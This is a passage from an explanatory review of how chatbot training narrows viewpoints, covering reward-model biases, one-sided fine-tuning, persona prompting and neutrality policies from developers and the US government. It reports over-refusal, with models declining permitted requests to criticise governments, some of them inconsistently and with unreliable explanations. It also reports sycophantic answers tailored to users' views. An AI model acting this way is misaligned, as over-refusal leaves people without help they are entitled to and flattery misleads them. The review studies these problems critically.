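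The evidence that raters cause the bias is also correlational. One of two equally correct replies can be clearer or better organised, and clear text may be more predictable, so part of α may reflect real quality even when replies are matched on correctness. To isolate the bias, researchers would need to vary how familiar a reply sounds while keeping its content and clarity the same.

If the bias extends to opinions, it would favour views that are common in the training text over equally reasonable but rarer ones. A larger or more diverse group of raters might not remove it, because people generally like what is familiar, although what sounds familiar differs between cultures. Zhang, Yu and colleagues therefore propose changing the prompt instead of the raters, by asking the chatbot for several answers with their probabilities.

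### What reward models favour

A reward model's scores can reflect opinions that the raters never expressed. In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Yang (2025) tested seven open reward models on 493 OpinionQA questions. Each model scored every possible answer, and Yang converted the scores into percentages and compared them with the answers of OpinionQA's 60 groups.

The reward models were closest to people from the American South and people with less formal education. People with incomes under $30,000 also ranked high, while some religious groups and people with more extreme political views ranked low. The seven models ranked the groups similarly, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. The correlation was highest for income (0.91) and political party (0.83), and close to zero for citizenship (0.05).

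This result is surprising because Santurkar and colleagues found that OpenAI's tuned models were closest to educated, high-income liberals. The two studies don't directly conflict, since they examined different models. The scoring method may also explain the result. Nearly equal scores produce nearly even percentages, and these, like random answers, look most similar to the groups whose members are most evenly split.

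Yang argues that the order of the scores is what matters for training. This is true when a system only picks the highest-scoring of several answers. When it maximises reward with a KL penalty, the size of the gaps between scores also matters, so two reward models that score the same answers highest could produce chatbots that differ in how often they give other answers.

Reward models also sometimes favoured stereotypes. In one test question, a Christian and a Muslim both flee the scene of a bombing. Nothing indicates who planted the bomb, so the right answer is that nobody can tell, but some models often gave the stereotyped answer to questions like this the highest score. Different models favoured different stereotypes, and Yang found no evidence that adding instructions or examples to the prompt overcame their biases.

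Some of these leanings come from the base model that developers turn into the reward model. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) compared reward models built on Llama with ones built on Gemma, Google's open model family, and found systematic differences in the values they favoured. The differences remained when the researchers trained their own reward models and controlled for the source and amount of preference data. The same human comparisons can therefore produce reward models that favour different values, depending on the base model. This is good causal evidence about reward models, but it doesn't show how large the effect is in a finished chatbot's answers.

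### When a model does the rating

Many developers now replace some or all human comparisons with a model's judgments, known as AI feedback. GPT-4 made the comparisons in UltraFeedback, a widely used open dataset. AI feedback is cheap enough to collect on a very large scale, but collecting more judgments from one model doesn't make the data represent more people.

A single model judge can also remove disagreement from the data before training begins. If 55% of people prefer answer A, human comparisons would record that split. But if a model judge picks A every time, A appears to have unanimous support, and the tuned model learns to give A almost always, even with a strong KL penalty. Real judges are less consistent than this, but in the experiments by Jang and colleagues, GPT-4o often gave the same survey answer 50 times out of 50.

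Developers can also tell the judge what to look for. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, a model evaluates replies against written principles. This moves much of the decision from raters to the people who write the principles. Ali and colleagues object that fixing principles in advance bypasses human disagreement and may impose a narrow set of values. But outsiders can read and criticise published principles, which is harder to do with the unrecorded habits of 28 raters.

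Users can write principles too, not only companies. Kirk and colleagues asked PRISM's participants to write their own instructions for a chatbot, and common themes included factual accuracy, professionalism and avoiding harm. People already agree on most of these. A list of the most common requests would give a judge little help with subjects like abortion or immigration, so the judge's own leanings could determine how it applies the principles to them.

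A model can apply a principle that its ordinary replies rarely reflect. In the Community Alignment experiment, GPT-4o judged replies using a written description of traditional and secular values, and it agreed with the researchers on about 86% of 120 test comparisons. Training on its choices led Llama to express traditional values when the replies being compared were varied, but had almost no effect when the judge used the same description to compare ordinary sampled replies.

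## Can a chatbot express a minority view when asked to?

A narrow default answer matters less if users can override it, for example by asking for the case for a universal basic income. Such requests often work when the prompt describes the view, but they work less well when it only names a group and leaves the model to infer what the members think. Training can also damage a model's ability to express a requested view, at least when it pushes the model hard towards one side.

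### Training a model towards one side

Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, tested what happens to steering as a model's default answers become one-sided. They used CDEval, a set of 2,953 questions about everyday decisions, such as whether to plan a trip in detail or leave the itinerary open. Each question offers two actions, which represent opposite ends of one of the psychologist Geert Hofstede's six cultural dimensions, such as individualism versus collectivism.

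For each dimension, the researchers trained one copy of a model to favour one end and a second copy to favour the other, making 12 copies per model. They used supervised fine-tuning on GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4, and also tried DPO on GPT-4.1 mini and RLHF on Llama 3.1. They then gave each copy questions it had not seen, in three forms. In the default form, they named no viewpoint. In the steering form, they described one end as a principle and told the model to follow it, even against its own recommendation. In the recognition form, they gave the same description but asked only which action expresses it. A model passes the steering or recognition test on a question only if it picks the matching action for both ends.

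The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 with supervised fine-tuning. The political questions come from a smaller experiment whose two sides were the majority positions of very liberal Democrats and very conservative Republicans in Pew surveys. The last column shows a fix the researchers tried afterwards.

| Questions | Test | Before training | After one-sided training | After the repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
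| Everyday values | Picks the trained side by default | 50% | 100% | 90% |
| | Follows both sides when told to | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |
| | Recognises both sides | 76% | 11% | 94% |
| Politics | Picks the trained side by default | 50% | 93% | 90% |
| | Follows both sides when told to | 46% | 31% | 66% |
| | Recognises both sides | 13% | 33% | 64% |

(The first figure for the default is 50% by construction, because the researchers trained equal numbers of copies towards each side.)

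On everyday values, Llama lost almost all its ability to follow the opposing side. Most of the loss came in the first 48 of more than 1,300 training steps, when the share of questions on which it followed both sides fell from 88% to 27%. The results were about the same for questions on work and family, which the researchers had left out of the training, so the models had learned to favour one side in general, not just a set of answers.

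A model can have a strong default and still be steerable, though. When the researchers used DPO on GPT-4.1 mini, the default moved almost completely to the trained side at every strength of the KL penalty. But with a strong penalty (β = 2), the model still took either side when asked on more than 80% of questions. With β = 0.05, which is within the range that Slocum and colleagues describe as usual, it did so on fewer than 25%.

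The researchers also used RLHF to test what happens when raters disagree. They imitated a population split 75 to 25 by reversing the preferred answer on a random quarter of the training questions. With the weakest KL penalty they tried, the model picked the majority's side by default on 93% of questions, about the same as when the labels were unanimous (92%). With a 55 to 45 split, the figure was 70%. With only one label per question, the reward model learned from the 75 to 25 split that the majority's side is generally better, and it favoured that side on nearly every question, including most of those with reversed labels.

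These experiments were deliberately one-sided and did not test deployed models. Commercial post-training mixes many goals, and few developers would train a chatbot on hundreds of value questions with the same side winning nearly every time. The experiments show that one-sided training can remove a model's ability to express other views, but not that this has happened in ChatGPT or Claude. For evidence on released models, Dierking and colleagues cite a study by Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, which found that instruction-tuned models were less steerable than their base versions across a broad range of tasks.

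### Unable or unwilling?

When a model fails to give a view it was asked for, it may be unable to recognise which answer fits that view, or it may recognise the answer and still not give it. The recognition test separates these cases. On most of the everyday questions where steering failed, the model also failed the recognition test. On a smaller set, it recognised the right answer but didn't give it. Dierking and colleagues conclude that refusal accounts for only a small share of the loss.

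Llama passed the recognition test on 11% of questions, while random guessing would pass on 25%, since a pass requires two correct answers in a row. So it seems to have picked the trained action whatever the prompt asked, which would make it fail both tests even if it still understood the opposing view.

Its written answers support this reading. The researchers removed the answer options, told the models to argue for a given side, and had GPT-5.6 Luna rate the replies from 1 to 7, where 4 is balanced and 7 fully expresses the requested side. When the models were asked to argue for the side that training opposed, Llama's average fell from 6.28 to 5.12. This is a real drop, but the average was still on the requested side, whereas the same copies almost never chose that side in multiple choice. GPT-4.1 mini's ratings for written replies stayed high through most of the training and declined only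 near the end.

The political results also show that recognition and steering don't always go together. During the one-sided training, recognition rose from 13% to 33% while steering fell from 46% to 31%. Before this training, Llama followed both groups on far more questions than it could correctly match to them.

To repair the one-sided copies of Llama, the researchers trained them further, using only recognition questions with correct answers for both sides. Steering returned to 95% on everyday values, and the default stayed on the trained side for 90% of questions. A developer could therefore keep a preferred default and still let users override it. However, the recognition and steering prompts have similar wording, and learning to recognise both sides means picking the untrained action half the time, so the repair may have worked by breaking the habit of picking the trained one. The written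 answers are better evidence because the repair never trained them. Their average score rose to 6.63, above the 6.28 before any training, although about 13% of the replies were unusable.

### Training on a population's own answers

If one-sided training narrows a model, training it on answers from many countries might widen it. In *Aligned but Flattened*, Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026) tested this by fine-tuning each of six small open models on World Values Survey answers from 20 people in each of 14 countries, including Nigeria and New Zealand. Every prompt described a person by country, region, sex, age, class, education and marital status. They then compared the models' answers with those of 80 respondents per country.

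Both of their scores use the same measure of similarity. For a question with ordered options,

similarity = 1 − |difference between the two answers| / (number of options − 1)

and for other questions it is 1 if the answers match and 0 if they don't. Alignment is the average similarity between the model's answer for a described person and the real person's answer. Diversity is the average of 1 − similarity between the model's answers for people from different countries. The researchers multiply both by 100.

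Suppose a Nigerian answers "do not trust at all", option 4 of 4, to a question about trusting foreigners, and a Uruguayan answers "trust somewhat", option 2. A model that answers 3 for both is one step from each, so its alignment is 67 and its diversity is 0. A model that answers 2 for the Nigerian and 4 for the Uruguayan has an alignment of 33 and a diversity of 67, the same diversity as the two people's real answers. Diversity therefore measures how much the answers vary, but not whether they vary in the right direction. Random answers on a four-point scale would have a diversity of about 42.

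Alignment rose in all six models, by between 1.7 and 11.9 points, while the variety of their answers fell:

| | Before training | After training | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity score | 17.5–31.2 | 0.5–10.6 | 37.9 |
| Different answers used per question | 2.1–2.7 | 1.1–1.7 | 3.6 |
| Answers that match people's most common choice | 39–42% | 46–58% | 50% |

Zhang, Xu and Zhang describe this as anchoring on the majority, which the last row only partly supports. A model that fully anchored on the majority would give the most common answer 100% of the time. These models gave almost everyone the same answer, but it was the most common one only about half the time. On trust in people of another nationality, 54% of respondents chose "trust somewhat", while nearly all the trained models answered "do not trust very much" every time. The researchers suggest that "do not trust very much" covers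 the answers on either side of it. However, an option chosen by more than half of people is always closest on average to everyone's answers, so "trust somewhat" would have earned a higher alignment score.

The researchers propose that less common views drop out because of a "low-rank simplicity bias", a tendency of neural networks to find solutions that use few independent dimensions. This bias would lead fine-tuning to squeeze cultural information into a small part of the network. To support this explanation, they recorded which neurons were most active for each question before and after fine-tuning. In most comparisons, fewer than 10% of the neurons that were most active before fine-tuning were still among the most active afterwards, and the newly active set was usually less than half the size of the old one.

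This evidence is weak. Counting active neurons is an indirect way to measure dimensions. The narrowing could also be a result of the flattening rather than its cause, since a model that gives everyone the same answer might use fewer neurons for that reason alone. The researchers say their analysis isn't a rigorous causal test.

The models' temperature setting may be a simpler explanation for much of the result. The researchers ran them at temperature 0, at which a model always gives its most probable answer. A model that had learned that 55% of Nigerians and 65% of Uruguayans choose the same option would give that option for both and score 0 for diversity, despite having learned about the difference and about the people who disagree. The untrained models varied more at the same setting, so training did change something, but the test can't show whether it removed the less common answers or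 only made them no longer the most probable. The small models that Skobelev and colleagues trained on survey answers came close to the human level of variety, which is evidence against an unavoidable structural limit.

### Answering as a member of a group

Persona prompting means telling a model to answer as a particular kind of person. Researchers use it to simulate survey respondents, and companies sell simulated users for product testing.

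*Large language models that replace human participants* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) compared chatbots' answers with those of 3,200 people in the United States, covering 16 identities defined by race, gender, age or disability. For each identity, some participants spoke for themselves, and others from outside the group answered as they imagined a member would. The researchers told four models from 2023, including GPT-4, to speak from the perspective of that identity. They then measured whether the models' free-form answers were closer to the group's own answers or to the outsiders' imitations.

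For several groups, the models' answers resembled those of the outsiders. When asked what life is like for the group, the models did this in 16 of 24 comparisons (four models and six measures of similarity) for non-binary people, 18 for people with impaired vision, and 23 for white people. On political questions, they did so in 27 of 48 comparisons for people with impaired vision but only 15 for white people. When answering a question about immigration as a person with impaired vision, GPT-4 wrote about not being able to see the crowds at the border, as though blindness must shape every opinion a blind person has.

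The proposed cause is that web text rarely identifies its author. A passage containing the words "a blind person" was often written about blind people by someone who isn't blind. Consistent with this explanation, replacing the label "Black man" in the prompt with a name common among Black Americans, such as Darnell Pierre, usually moved the answers closer to what Black participants had written, though not all the way.

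The models also made each group seem more uniform than it is. On nearly every measure, 100 answers from a model varied less than 100 answers from people. When GPT-4 spoke as a non-binary person, for example, it often described how hard it is to have one's pronouns ignored, while real participants disagreed about pronouns and about who counts as non-binary. At a temperature of 1.4, GPT-4 became incoherent, but its answers still varied less in meaning than people's. One of the four models had been trained on data without moralising replies, and its answers also varied less than people's, so safety training can't be the whole cause.

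Newer models still have the second problem. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues, 2026) simulated World Values Survey respondents from ten countries with 12 recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Naming the country moved the answers towards those of real respondents there, but not far enough, and the simulated respondents varied much less than real ones. The researchers used the probabilities of all the options instead of only the top answer, so temperature 0 can't explain the low variation.

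Part of the difficulty is the gap between describing opinions and expressing them, which Jang and colleagues found in GPT-4o. In *Speak vs. Know*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026) told three open models to respond as a typical member of a group and read the answer from the probabilities of the option letters. They separately asked the models what percentage of the group would choose each option. The two methods gave different top answers on 37% of World Values Survey questions. The stated percentages matched answers from 66 countries and regions better, scoring 0.84 to 0.88 on the OpinionQA measure, compared with 0.77 to 0.80 for the letter probabilities. But the top answers from the two methods were about equally close to people's most common answer. The stated percentages were better mainly at showing how much people disagree, which is lost when a model answers as a member of the group.

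In *Readable, Faithful, Used*, Robbani (2026) found a similar gap inside one small model, Mistral 7B. At certain points in the network, groups that disagreed more in Pew surveys were also further apart in the model's internal representation, with a correlation of up to 0.63. Yet replacing the whole identity in the prompt changed the model's answers by less than 2% of their distance from the survey results, and not reliably towards the new group's views. An estimate taken directly from one part of the network was 21–31% closer to the survey results than the model's own answers, but it hardly ever showed which groups favoured an option more on a particular question.

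### Where steering works

Prompting worked better in other tests. Before the one-sided training, Llama 3.1 usually took whichever side the prompt described. In the experiment by Zhang, Milli and colleagues, a general instruction was enough to get traditional replies from Llama 3.3. Naming a group improved Phi-3-mini's answers to single questions for most of the groups that Williams and colleagues tested.

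Misportrayal also depends on the task. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson found it when models answered questions about a group's experience and politics. They found none when models judged whether a message was toxic or rewrote a text more positively, because the identity in the prompt made little difference in those tasks.

Models also differ in how much a prompt can change their answers. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) used prompts to steer models towards either government power or individual rights in English, Romanian and Chinese. Gemma 3 27B's answers shifted a great deal in all three languages, while Claude Sonnet 4 resisted the steering in some of them. A developer may want a model to resist on this subject, but a user can't easily tell whether the limit is deliberate or the model has lost the ability to express the view. A limit that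 depends on the language is also hard to defend as policy.

Models represent hard-to-represent populations best when the prompt describes a person's values instead of naming a group. Abels and colleagues took real people's answers to the questions behind the Inglehart–Welzel map, turned each person's answers into a short description, and told the models to answer other survey questions as that person. For most combinations of model and country, the models' average answers were closer to the real ones than when the prompt gave a country name or a demographic profile. The improvement was largest for countries such as Ghana, which the models had represented badly with the other prompts. Adding the person's nationality to the description made only a modest difference.

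This method has an advantage over ordinary prompts because it starts from what people in the country have already said. Some of the test questions are also close to the descriptions. For example, one asks how important religion is in the person's life, and the map is partly based on the importance of God. The averages improved, but the simulated answers remained too similar to one another until the researchers corrected their spread statistically.

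### Asking for a view and speaking for a group

Llama 3.1 followed both sides on 88% of everyday questions when the prompt spelled out a principle, but on only 46% of political questions when the two sides were groups of voters. This is only a loose comparison because the questions were different, but it agrees with Abels and colleagues' finding that a model does better when it is given a view than when it has to guess the view from a label.

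The two requests also carry different risks. A user who asks for the best argument against a higher minimum wage can judge it on its merits, and who holds it matters little. But asking what blind people think about immigration produces a claim about real people, and a sighted user may find an outsider's stereotype convincing. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson compare this with a longer history of people speaking for others. For example, carers and relatives of autistic people have pressed for medical treatment while autistic people's own requests for accommodation and less stigma went unheard.

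A model can misrepresent a group even when it correctly identifies the group's most common view, if that is the only view it gives. *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* (2026) describes methods that train or prompt a model to take the stance a group most often takes. The model's answers then leave out members who disagree, like the minority in the imagined survey on inequality. A better reply to a question about what a group thinks would report the range of its members' answers and how common each one is. In the tests by Liu and colleagues, models were also more accurate when they reported this range than when they answered as a typical member.

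## When should a chatbot give a neutral or inoffensive answer, and who decides?

Chatbots avoid taking sides partly because training happens to reward replies that few raters dislike, and partly because developers intend it. Developers publish rules for contested questions, and governments have begun to set conditions of their own. Under most of the developers' rules, a chatbot should give a balanced answer by default and a one-sided answer on request. It is harder to decide which questions count as contested and where the middle lies between the two sides.

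### What developers tell their models to do

The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how it wants its models to behave. The company announced the current version on 29 October 2026, in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, and organised it around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. The new version keeps objectivity as a default, according to the Taiwanese news report *OpenAI 更新 GPT 模型行為準則 聚焦五大核心價值提升 AI 倫理* (林, 2026). Users and developers can ask for a particular viewpoint, but the model shouldn't adopt one based on a guess about what the user would like. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new text with the old and judged them similar in philosophy and in practice.

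In the version that OpenAI (2025) published the previous October, the default was meant to vary with the kind of question. On factual questions, the model should favour the positions with the strongest evidence. On moral questions, such as whether euthanasia should be legal, it should describe laws, social norms and cultural perspectives without taking a stance. The exception is fundamental violations of human rights, such as slavery and genocide, which it should plainly call wrong. Where several views are significant, it should give the best arguments for each, with attention in proportion to how widely people accept the view and how good the evidence is.

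In the same document, OpenAI told its models to argue for almost any position on request. Its examples include an essay in favour of limiting buildings to three storeys and an argument that Stalin was a good leader. In the Stalin example, the model may mention the millions of deaths but shouldn't refuse the task. OpenAI also warned against hedging where nobody seriously disagrees. A model asked whether tall people should be allowed to play sports should say yes rather than call the question complex. In Sorensen and colleagues' terms, the policy combines Overton pluralism by default with steerable pluralism on request.

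OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains why a model may adjust its tone to the context but may set aside objectivity only when explicitly instructed. Users who have to ask for a different stance can see that it has changed. The rule protects people less when they use a chatbot that another company has built on OpenAI's model. In one example from the 2025 version of the Model Spec, a developer instructs the model to oppose affirmative action, and a person who asks about the policy may never know about that instruction.

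Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, prescribes similar behaviour for slightly different reasons. It compares Claude to a judge, mediator or civil servant, who serves people across political divides. By default, Claude should give balanced information on contested questions, use neutral terms over loaded ones, and not volunteer opinions on divisive political issues. Where the evidence is clear, it should state the facts plainly even if some people find them unwelcome. Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with Anthropic's emphasis on character, but a chatbot following either document would give much the same reply on a question like abortion.

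*Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), also published by Anthropic, tests the result with 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. The two requests in each pair ask for the same kind of help from opposite political sides, and a model grades whether the replies are equally thorough and willing to help. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was even-handed on 94% of the pairs, compared with 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4.

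Differences of a point or two mean little, since Anthropic designed the test and a Claude model graded the replies. The pairs also come mainly from American politics and have two sides each. Two replies can match in quality while both leave out a third position, so a model could score high and still have the low coverage of viewpoints that Poole-Dayan and colleagues found.

Chinese developers such as DeepSeek work under rules that define acceptable answers more directly. Since August 2023, China's interim measures on generative AI have required services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values" and have banned content that incites people to subvert state power. Under a 2024 technical standard, developers had to keep two lists of test questions. A model had to refuse at least 95% of the questions on the first list and no more than 5% of those on the second, which covered subjects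 such as China's political system and history. To comply, a model therefore had to discuss the political system acceptably rather than avoid politics altogether.

### What the US government asks of the models it buys

President Trump's executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, signed in July 2025, set two conditions for language models that federal agencies buy. The first is truth-seeking, which includes historical accuracy and admitting uncertainty. The second is ideological neutrality, which means that models should be nonpartisan tools that don't favour "ideological dogmas". The order names diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) as one of these. Developers may not intentionally build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

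The Office of Management and Budget told agencies how to apply this in December 2025, in memorandum M-26-04. Agencies must write the two principles into their contracts and obtain documents such as the vendor's acceptable-use policy and a description of the model. They also need a way for staff to report answers that break the principles. The memorandum gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to update their procedures. It relies mostly on disclosure and sets no minimum score for models on a test of bias.

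The exception for judgments that a user requests resembles OpenAI's rule about explicit instructions. The order's use of DEI as an example of dogma is harder to reconcile with neutrality. Americans disagree about DEI, and a balanced account would present it as one side of a dispute, as OpenAI's 2025 examples do with affirmative action. A government that lists only one side's ideas as dogma has taken a position. The effect depends on how agencies interpret the order, because a model that gives both sides of the DEI debate could satisfy its wording.

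The order covers federal purchases, not the chatbots that the public uses. A company could build a separate version for the government, but giving all its customers the same defaults might be cheaper.

### The case for staying out of it

The best argument for neutral defaults is the number of people a chatbot reaches. OpenAI describes its models as interacting with hundreds of millions of people. If a default answer changed the minds of 1% of 300 million users, it would move three million people in the same direction. Newspaper columnists also take sides, but their readers chose the paper, and columnists who disagree partly cancel out each other's influence.

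Experiments show that a model can shift users' opinions without users asking it to. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023), 1,506 people wrote a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote with an assistant that the researchers had set up to favour one answer. Their posts leaned towards that answer, and so did their responses to a survey afterwards. The experiment measured opinions soon after the writing, so it doesn't show how long such a shift lasts. It also covered only one subject, on which many people probably had no firm view, so it doesn't show whether the shift would occur on a subject like abortion.

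People also often ask a chatbot about a contested subject without wanting its opinion. Somebody who asks how a wealth tax works wants an explanation, and a verdict on whether the tax is fair would be intrusive. Professionals such as librarians follow a similar norm. They find books on both sides of a debate without saying which side is right, and we don't usually think this makes them less helpful.

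Some views are also false, or harmful to the people they concern. This is a good reason to restrict which views appear in the default answer, but a weaker reason to make that answer neutral, because a neutral survey of views can create false balance. The 2025 Model Spec addressed this by basing the attention each view receives on the evidence for it as well as on how widely it is accepted.

### The case against

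Someone has to decide what counts as a neutral answer. The 2025 Model Spec's instruction to give views attention in proportion to their acceptance doesn't specify whose acceptance counts. On whether homosexuality is acceptable, a reply weighted by opinion in Sweden would look very different from one weighted by opinion in Ghana. The exception for fundamental human rights is similarly unclear in disputed cases. Few people today would object to a chatbot that condemns slavery, but people in different countries disagree about whether the death penalty or a ban on abortion violates a fundamental right. Deciding whether the exception applies to these questions is a moral judgment.

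ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026) gives an example from the study by Waight, Yang and colleagues of how a seemingly neutral answer can change with the language of the question. When asked in English whether China is a democracy, ChatGPT answered that it is not generally considered one. When asked in Chinese, it answered that this depends on how one defines "democracy". Both replies are mild, and a reader who saw only one could easily take it for the neutral answer.

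Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible—But Here Is How to Approximate It* that no model can be fully neutral, because selecting facts and words favours some views. They conclude that developers should aim for approximations, for instance by presenting several views or being open about a model's leanings. This seems like the right standard, since some judges are much more impartial than others even though none is perfectly impartial.

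Hedging also withholds help. When a chatbot only lists considerations on a contested medical or legal choice, users without a well-informed friend or a good library lose more than those who have one. OpenAI went further in 2025 and called a refusal to discuss a polarising topic "itself a form of agenda", arguing that silence favours the status quo.

What counts as inoffensive also depends on the audience. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that, under the current Model Spec, models should follow relevant social norms. This is clearly useful for advising users that throwing away bread in Türkiye or giving chrysanthemums in France can offend. But when the topic is criticism of a king, following the local norm can mean helping to enforce a law against insulting him.

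### Ten models and a protest flyer

For *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions on Facebook and Instagram, tested whether this happens. In March 2026, researchers put seven requests to ten models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. Two requests asked for criticism, one as a protest flyer and the other as a satirical limerick. Three asked for a yes-or-no opinion, such as whether the user should support a government. The last two involved violence against the authorities.

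Each request named one of four targets, such as a leader or a ruling party, in one of ten places. Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities. Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States have no such laws or rarely enforce them. The researchers sent each request five times, in English and from an Australian internet address, which produced 13,524 usable replies. Automatic classifiers sorted the replies into refusals and compliance, and agreed with human reviewers on 97% of a test sample.

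Overall, the models refused 14% of the requests for criticism of authorities in the permissive places and 34% in the restrictive ones. The Oversight Board gives both figures for eight of the models:

| Model | Refusals, permissive places | Refusals, restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
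| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16% | 59% |

A model can treat the American left and right alike and still treat Donald Trump and Xi Jinping differently. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was even-handed on 94% of the pairs in Anthropic's own test, wrote the flyer against Trump in all five attempts and the flyer against Xi in none. In one refusal, it wrote that it couldn't critique Xi "or any other political leader" for use in a protest, a rule it evidently didn't apply to Trump. Gemini 3 Pro often mentioned laws against insulting the monarch when it refused to criticise the kings of Thailand and Cambodia. The Oversight Board warns that such explanations are not reliable evidence of why a model refused, but users have no way of knowing that.

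Some of the refusals may come from concern for people's safety. The flyer request described a protest in the country concerned, and someone handing out such a flyer in Bangkok risks prison. Models refused flyers more often than limericks, which fits this explanation. The explanation also weakens the report's example of a demonstrator in Brisbane who can't get help with a flyer about China, since none of the prompts described a protest in Australia. Even so, a model could write the flyer and add a warning. The protester is usually better placed than the model to judge the danger, and a refusal takes the decision away from them.

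Speech laws don't explain the whole pattern either. Taiwan has strong protections for free speech, yet Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 47.5% of requests to criticise its authorities, compared with 7.5% for the other places with permissive speech laws. For Claude Opus 4.1, the figures were 82.5% and 47.5%. The models may have learned to treat anything close to a tense subject as risky.

The size of the effect is uncertain because the study covered only ten places. After allowing for differences between models, places and targets, the researchers estimated that the odds of a refusal were 8.6 times as high for the restrictive places, with a plausible range from 2.8 to 27. The Oversight Board doesn't claim to know the cause, which could be the training text, post-training or deliberate restrictions. It tested the models directly rather than through the companies' apps, where extra instructions could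 change the results.

On the opinion questions, by contrast, models declined to give a yes or no 41% of the time for both groups of places. The researchers counted a reply as a refusal if it presented both sides about equally and reached no verdict, so many of these refusals are the balanced answers that the Model Spec and Claude's constitution call for. Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 3 Flash rarely gave an opinion, while Grok, Llama and the DeepSeek models nearly always did.

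Gemini 3 Flash therefore did roughly what the written policies describe, giving no opinions of its own but writing criticism of any government on request. This shows that a model can withhold opinions without refusing to help users write about theirs. But Gemini 3 Flash also justified violence against the authorities more often than the other models did, in 46% of cases, so its developers may have achieved some of that consistency by setting looser limits in general.

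When models did answer yes or no, they were more likely to recommend supporting governments in the permissive places, but also more likely to say there were no good reasons to protest against governments in the restrictive ones. The models' reasons mentioned risk in 57% of the replies that advised against protest in the restrictive places, compared with 12% for the permissive places. A user who saw only the "no" could mistake a warning about danger for approval of the government.

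DeepSeek's models stood out for favouring China's authorities. DeepSeek-V3.2 did so in all 60 of its usable replies, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 84% of its 56. R1 favoured Turkey's authorities only 2% of the time, so it doesn't simply favour whoever is in power. These samples are small, but the difference is very large, and it fits the rules that Chinese developers have to follow.

### One question under four policies

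In the imagined survey on income inequality, 55% chose a higher minimum wage and the other 45% split among three other policies. If a user asked a chatbot for the best way to reduce inequality, the answer would depend on the chatbot's default.

| Policy | What the user gets | Who gains | Who loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decline | No answer | The developer, which avoids complaints of bias | Everyone who wanted help, especially people with few other sources |
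| Balanced survey | The four policies, with arguments and levels of support | Undecided users, and the 45% whose view would otherwise be missing | People who wanted a recommendation, and holders of any view left off the list |
| Majority answer | The case for a higher minimum wage | The 55%, and anyone who wants a quick answer | The other 45%, and undecided users who never hear of the alternatives |
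| Answer fitted to the user | The policy the model thinks the user favours | Users it reads correctly, who get an agreeable reply | Users it misreads, and anyone who would have learned from disagreement |

The fitted answer is the most tempting for a company that measures satisfaction. If the model guessed people's views correctly 70% of the time, 70% of users would hear their own opinion, compared with 55% under the majority policy. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found that a reply's agreement with the user's beliefs was among the best predictors of which reply people preferred. Models also drift towards fitted answers when they are supposed to give a range of views. The PLURALEVAL study found that replies cover fewer views once users reveal their own.

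Tailoring an answer to the user can be appropriate, since the right answer to a question about customs depends on the place. The objection applies to questions on which the user is still making up their mind, because the chatbot guesses the user's politics and ends up arguing for what they already think.

Users seem to accept balanced replies fairly well. *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations* (Westwood, Grimmer and Hall, 2025) reports how 10,007 Americans rated replies by 24 models to 30 political questions. Both Democrats and Republicans saw most of the models as leaning left on many of the questions. When the researchers instructed the models to be neutral, the replies expressed more ambivalence, people rated them as less slanted, and Republicans became slightly more interested in using the models. These ratings measure how neutral a reply appears.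 They don't show whether readers learned more from it, and a vague reply could score as well as a thorough one because both appear neutral.

On questions of value, a balanced survey is the most defensible default of the four, provided the chatbot will also give a recommendation or argue one side when asked. It is the only one that would include the view of the 10% who favour tax cuts, and it doesn't push undecided users towards any view. But these benefits depend on the survey covering the range of views people hold, and the Overton benchmark showed that a chatbot can appear to give a balanced survey while leaving out most of what people think.

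### Asking the public to write the rules

Companies currently decide these defaults mostly by themselves. According to OpenAI, anyone at the company can propose a change to its Model Spec, dozens of employees have contributed text, and staff from several departments approve the final version. OpenAI also says that real consensus is often possible once people write the trade-offs down precisely. This is encouraging, but the consensus is only among employees of one company.

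*Collective Constitutional AI* describes a 2023 attempt by Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, to involve the public in choosing the principles a chatbot should follow. About 1,000 Americans, selected to resemble the adult population, voted on one another's proposals and could add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on Polis, an online platform that groups people who vote alike.

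The voters fell into two groups that agreed on most statements. To choose principles, the researchers looked for support in both groups and not only in the total. Roughly,

consensus score = share of group 1 that agrees × share of group 2 that agrees

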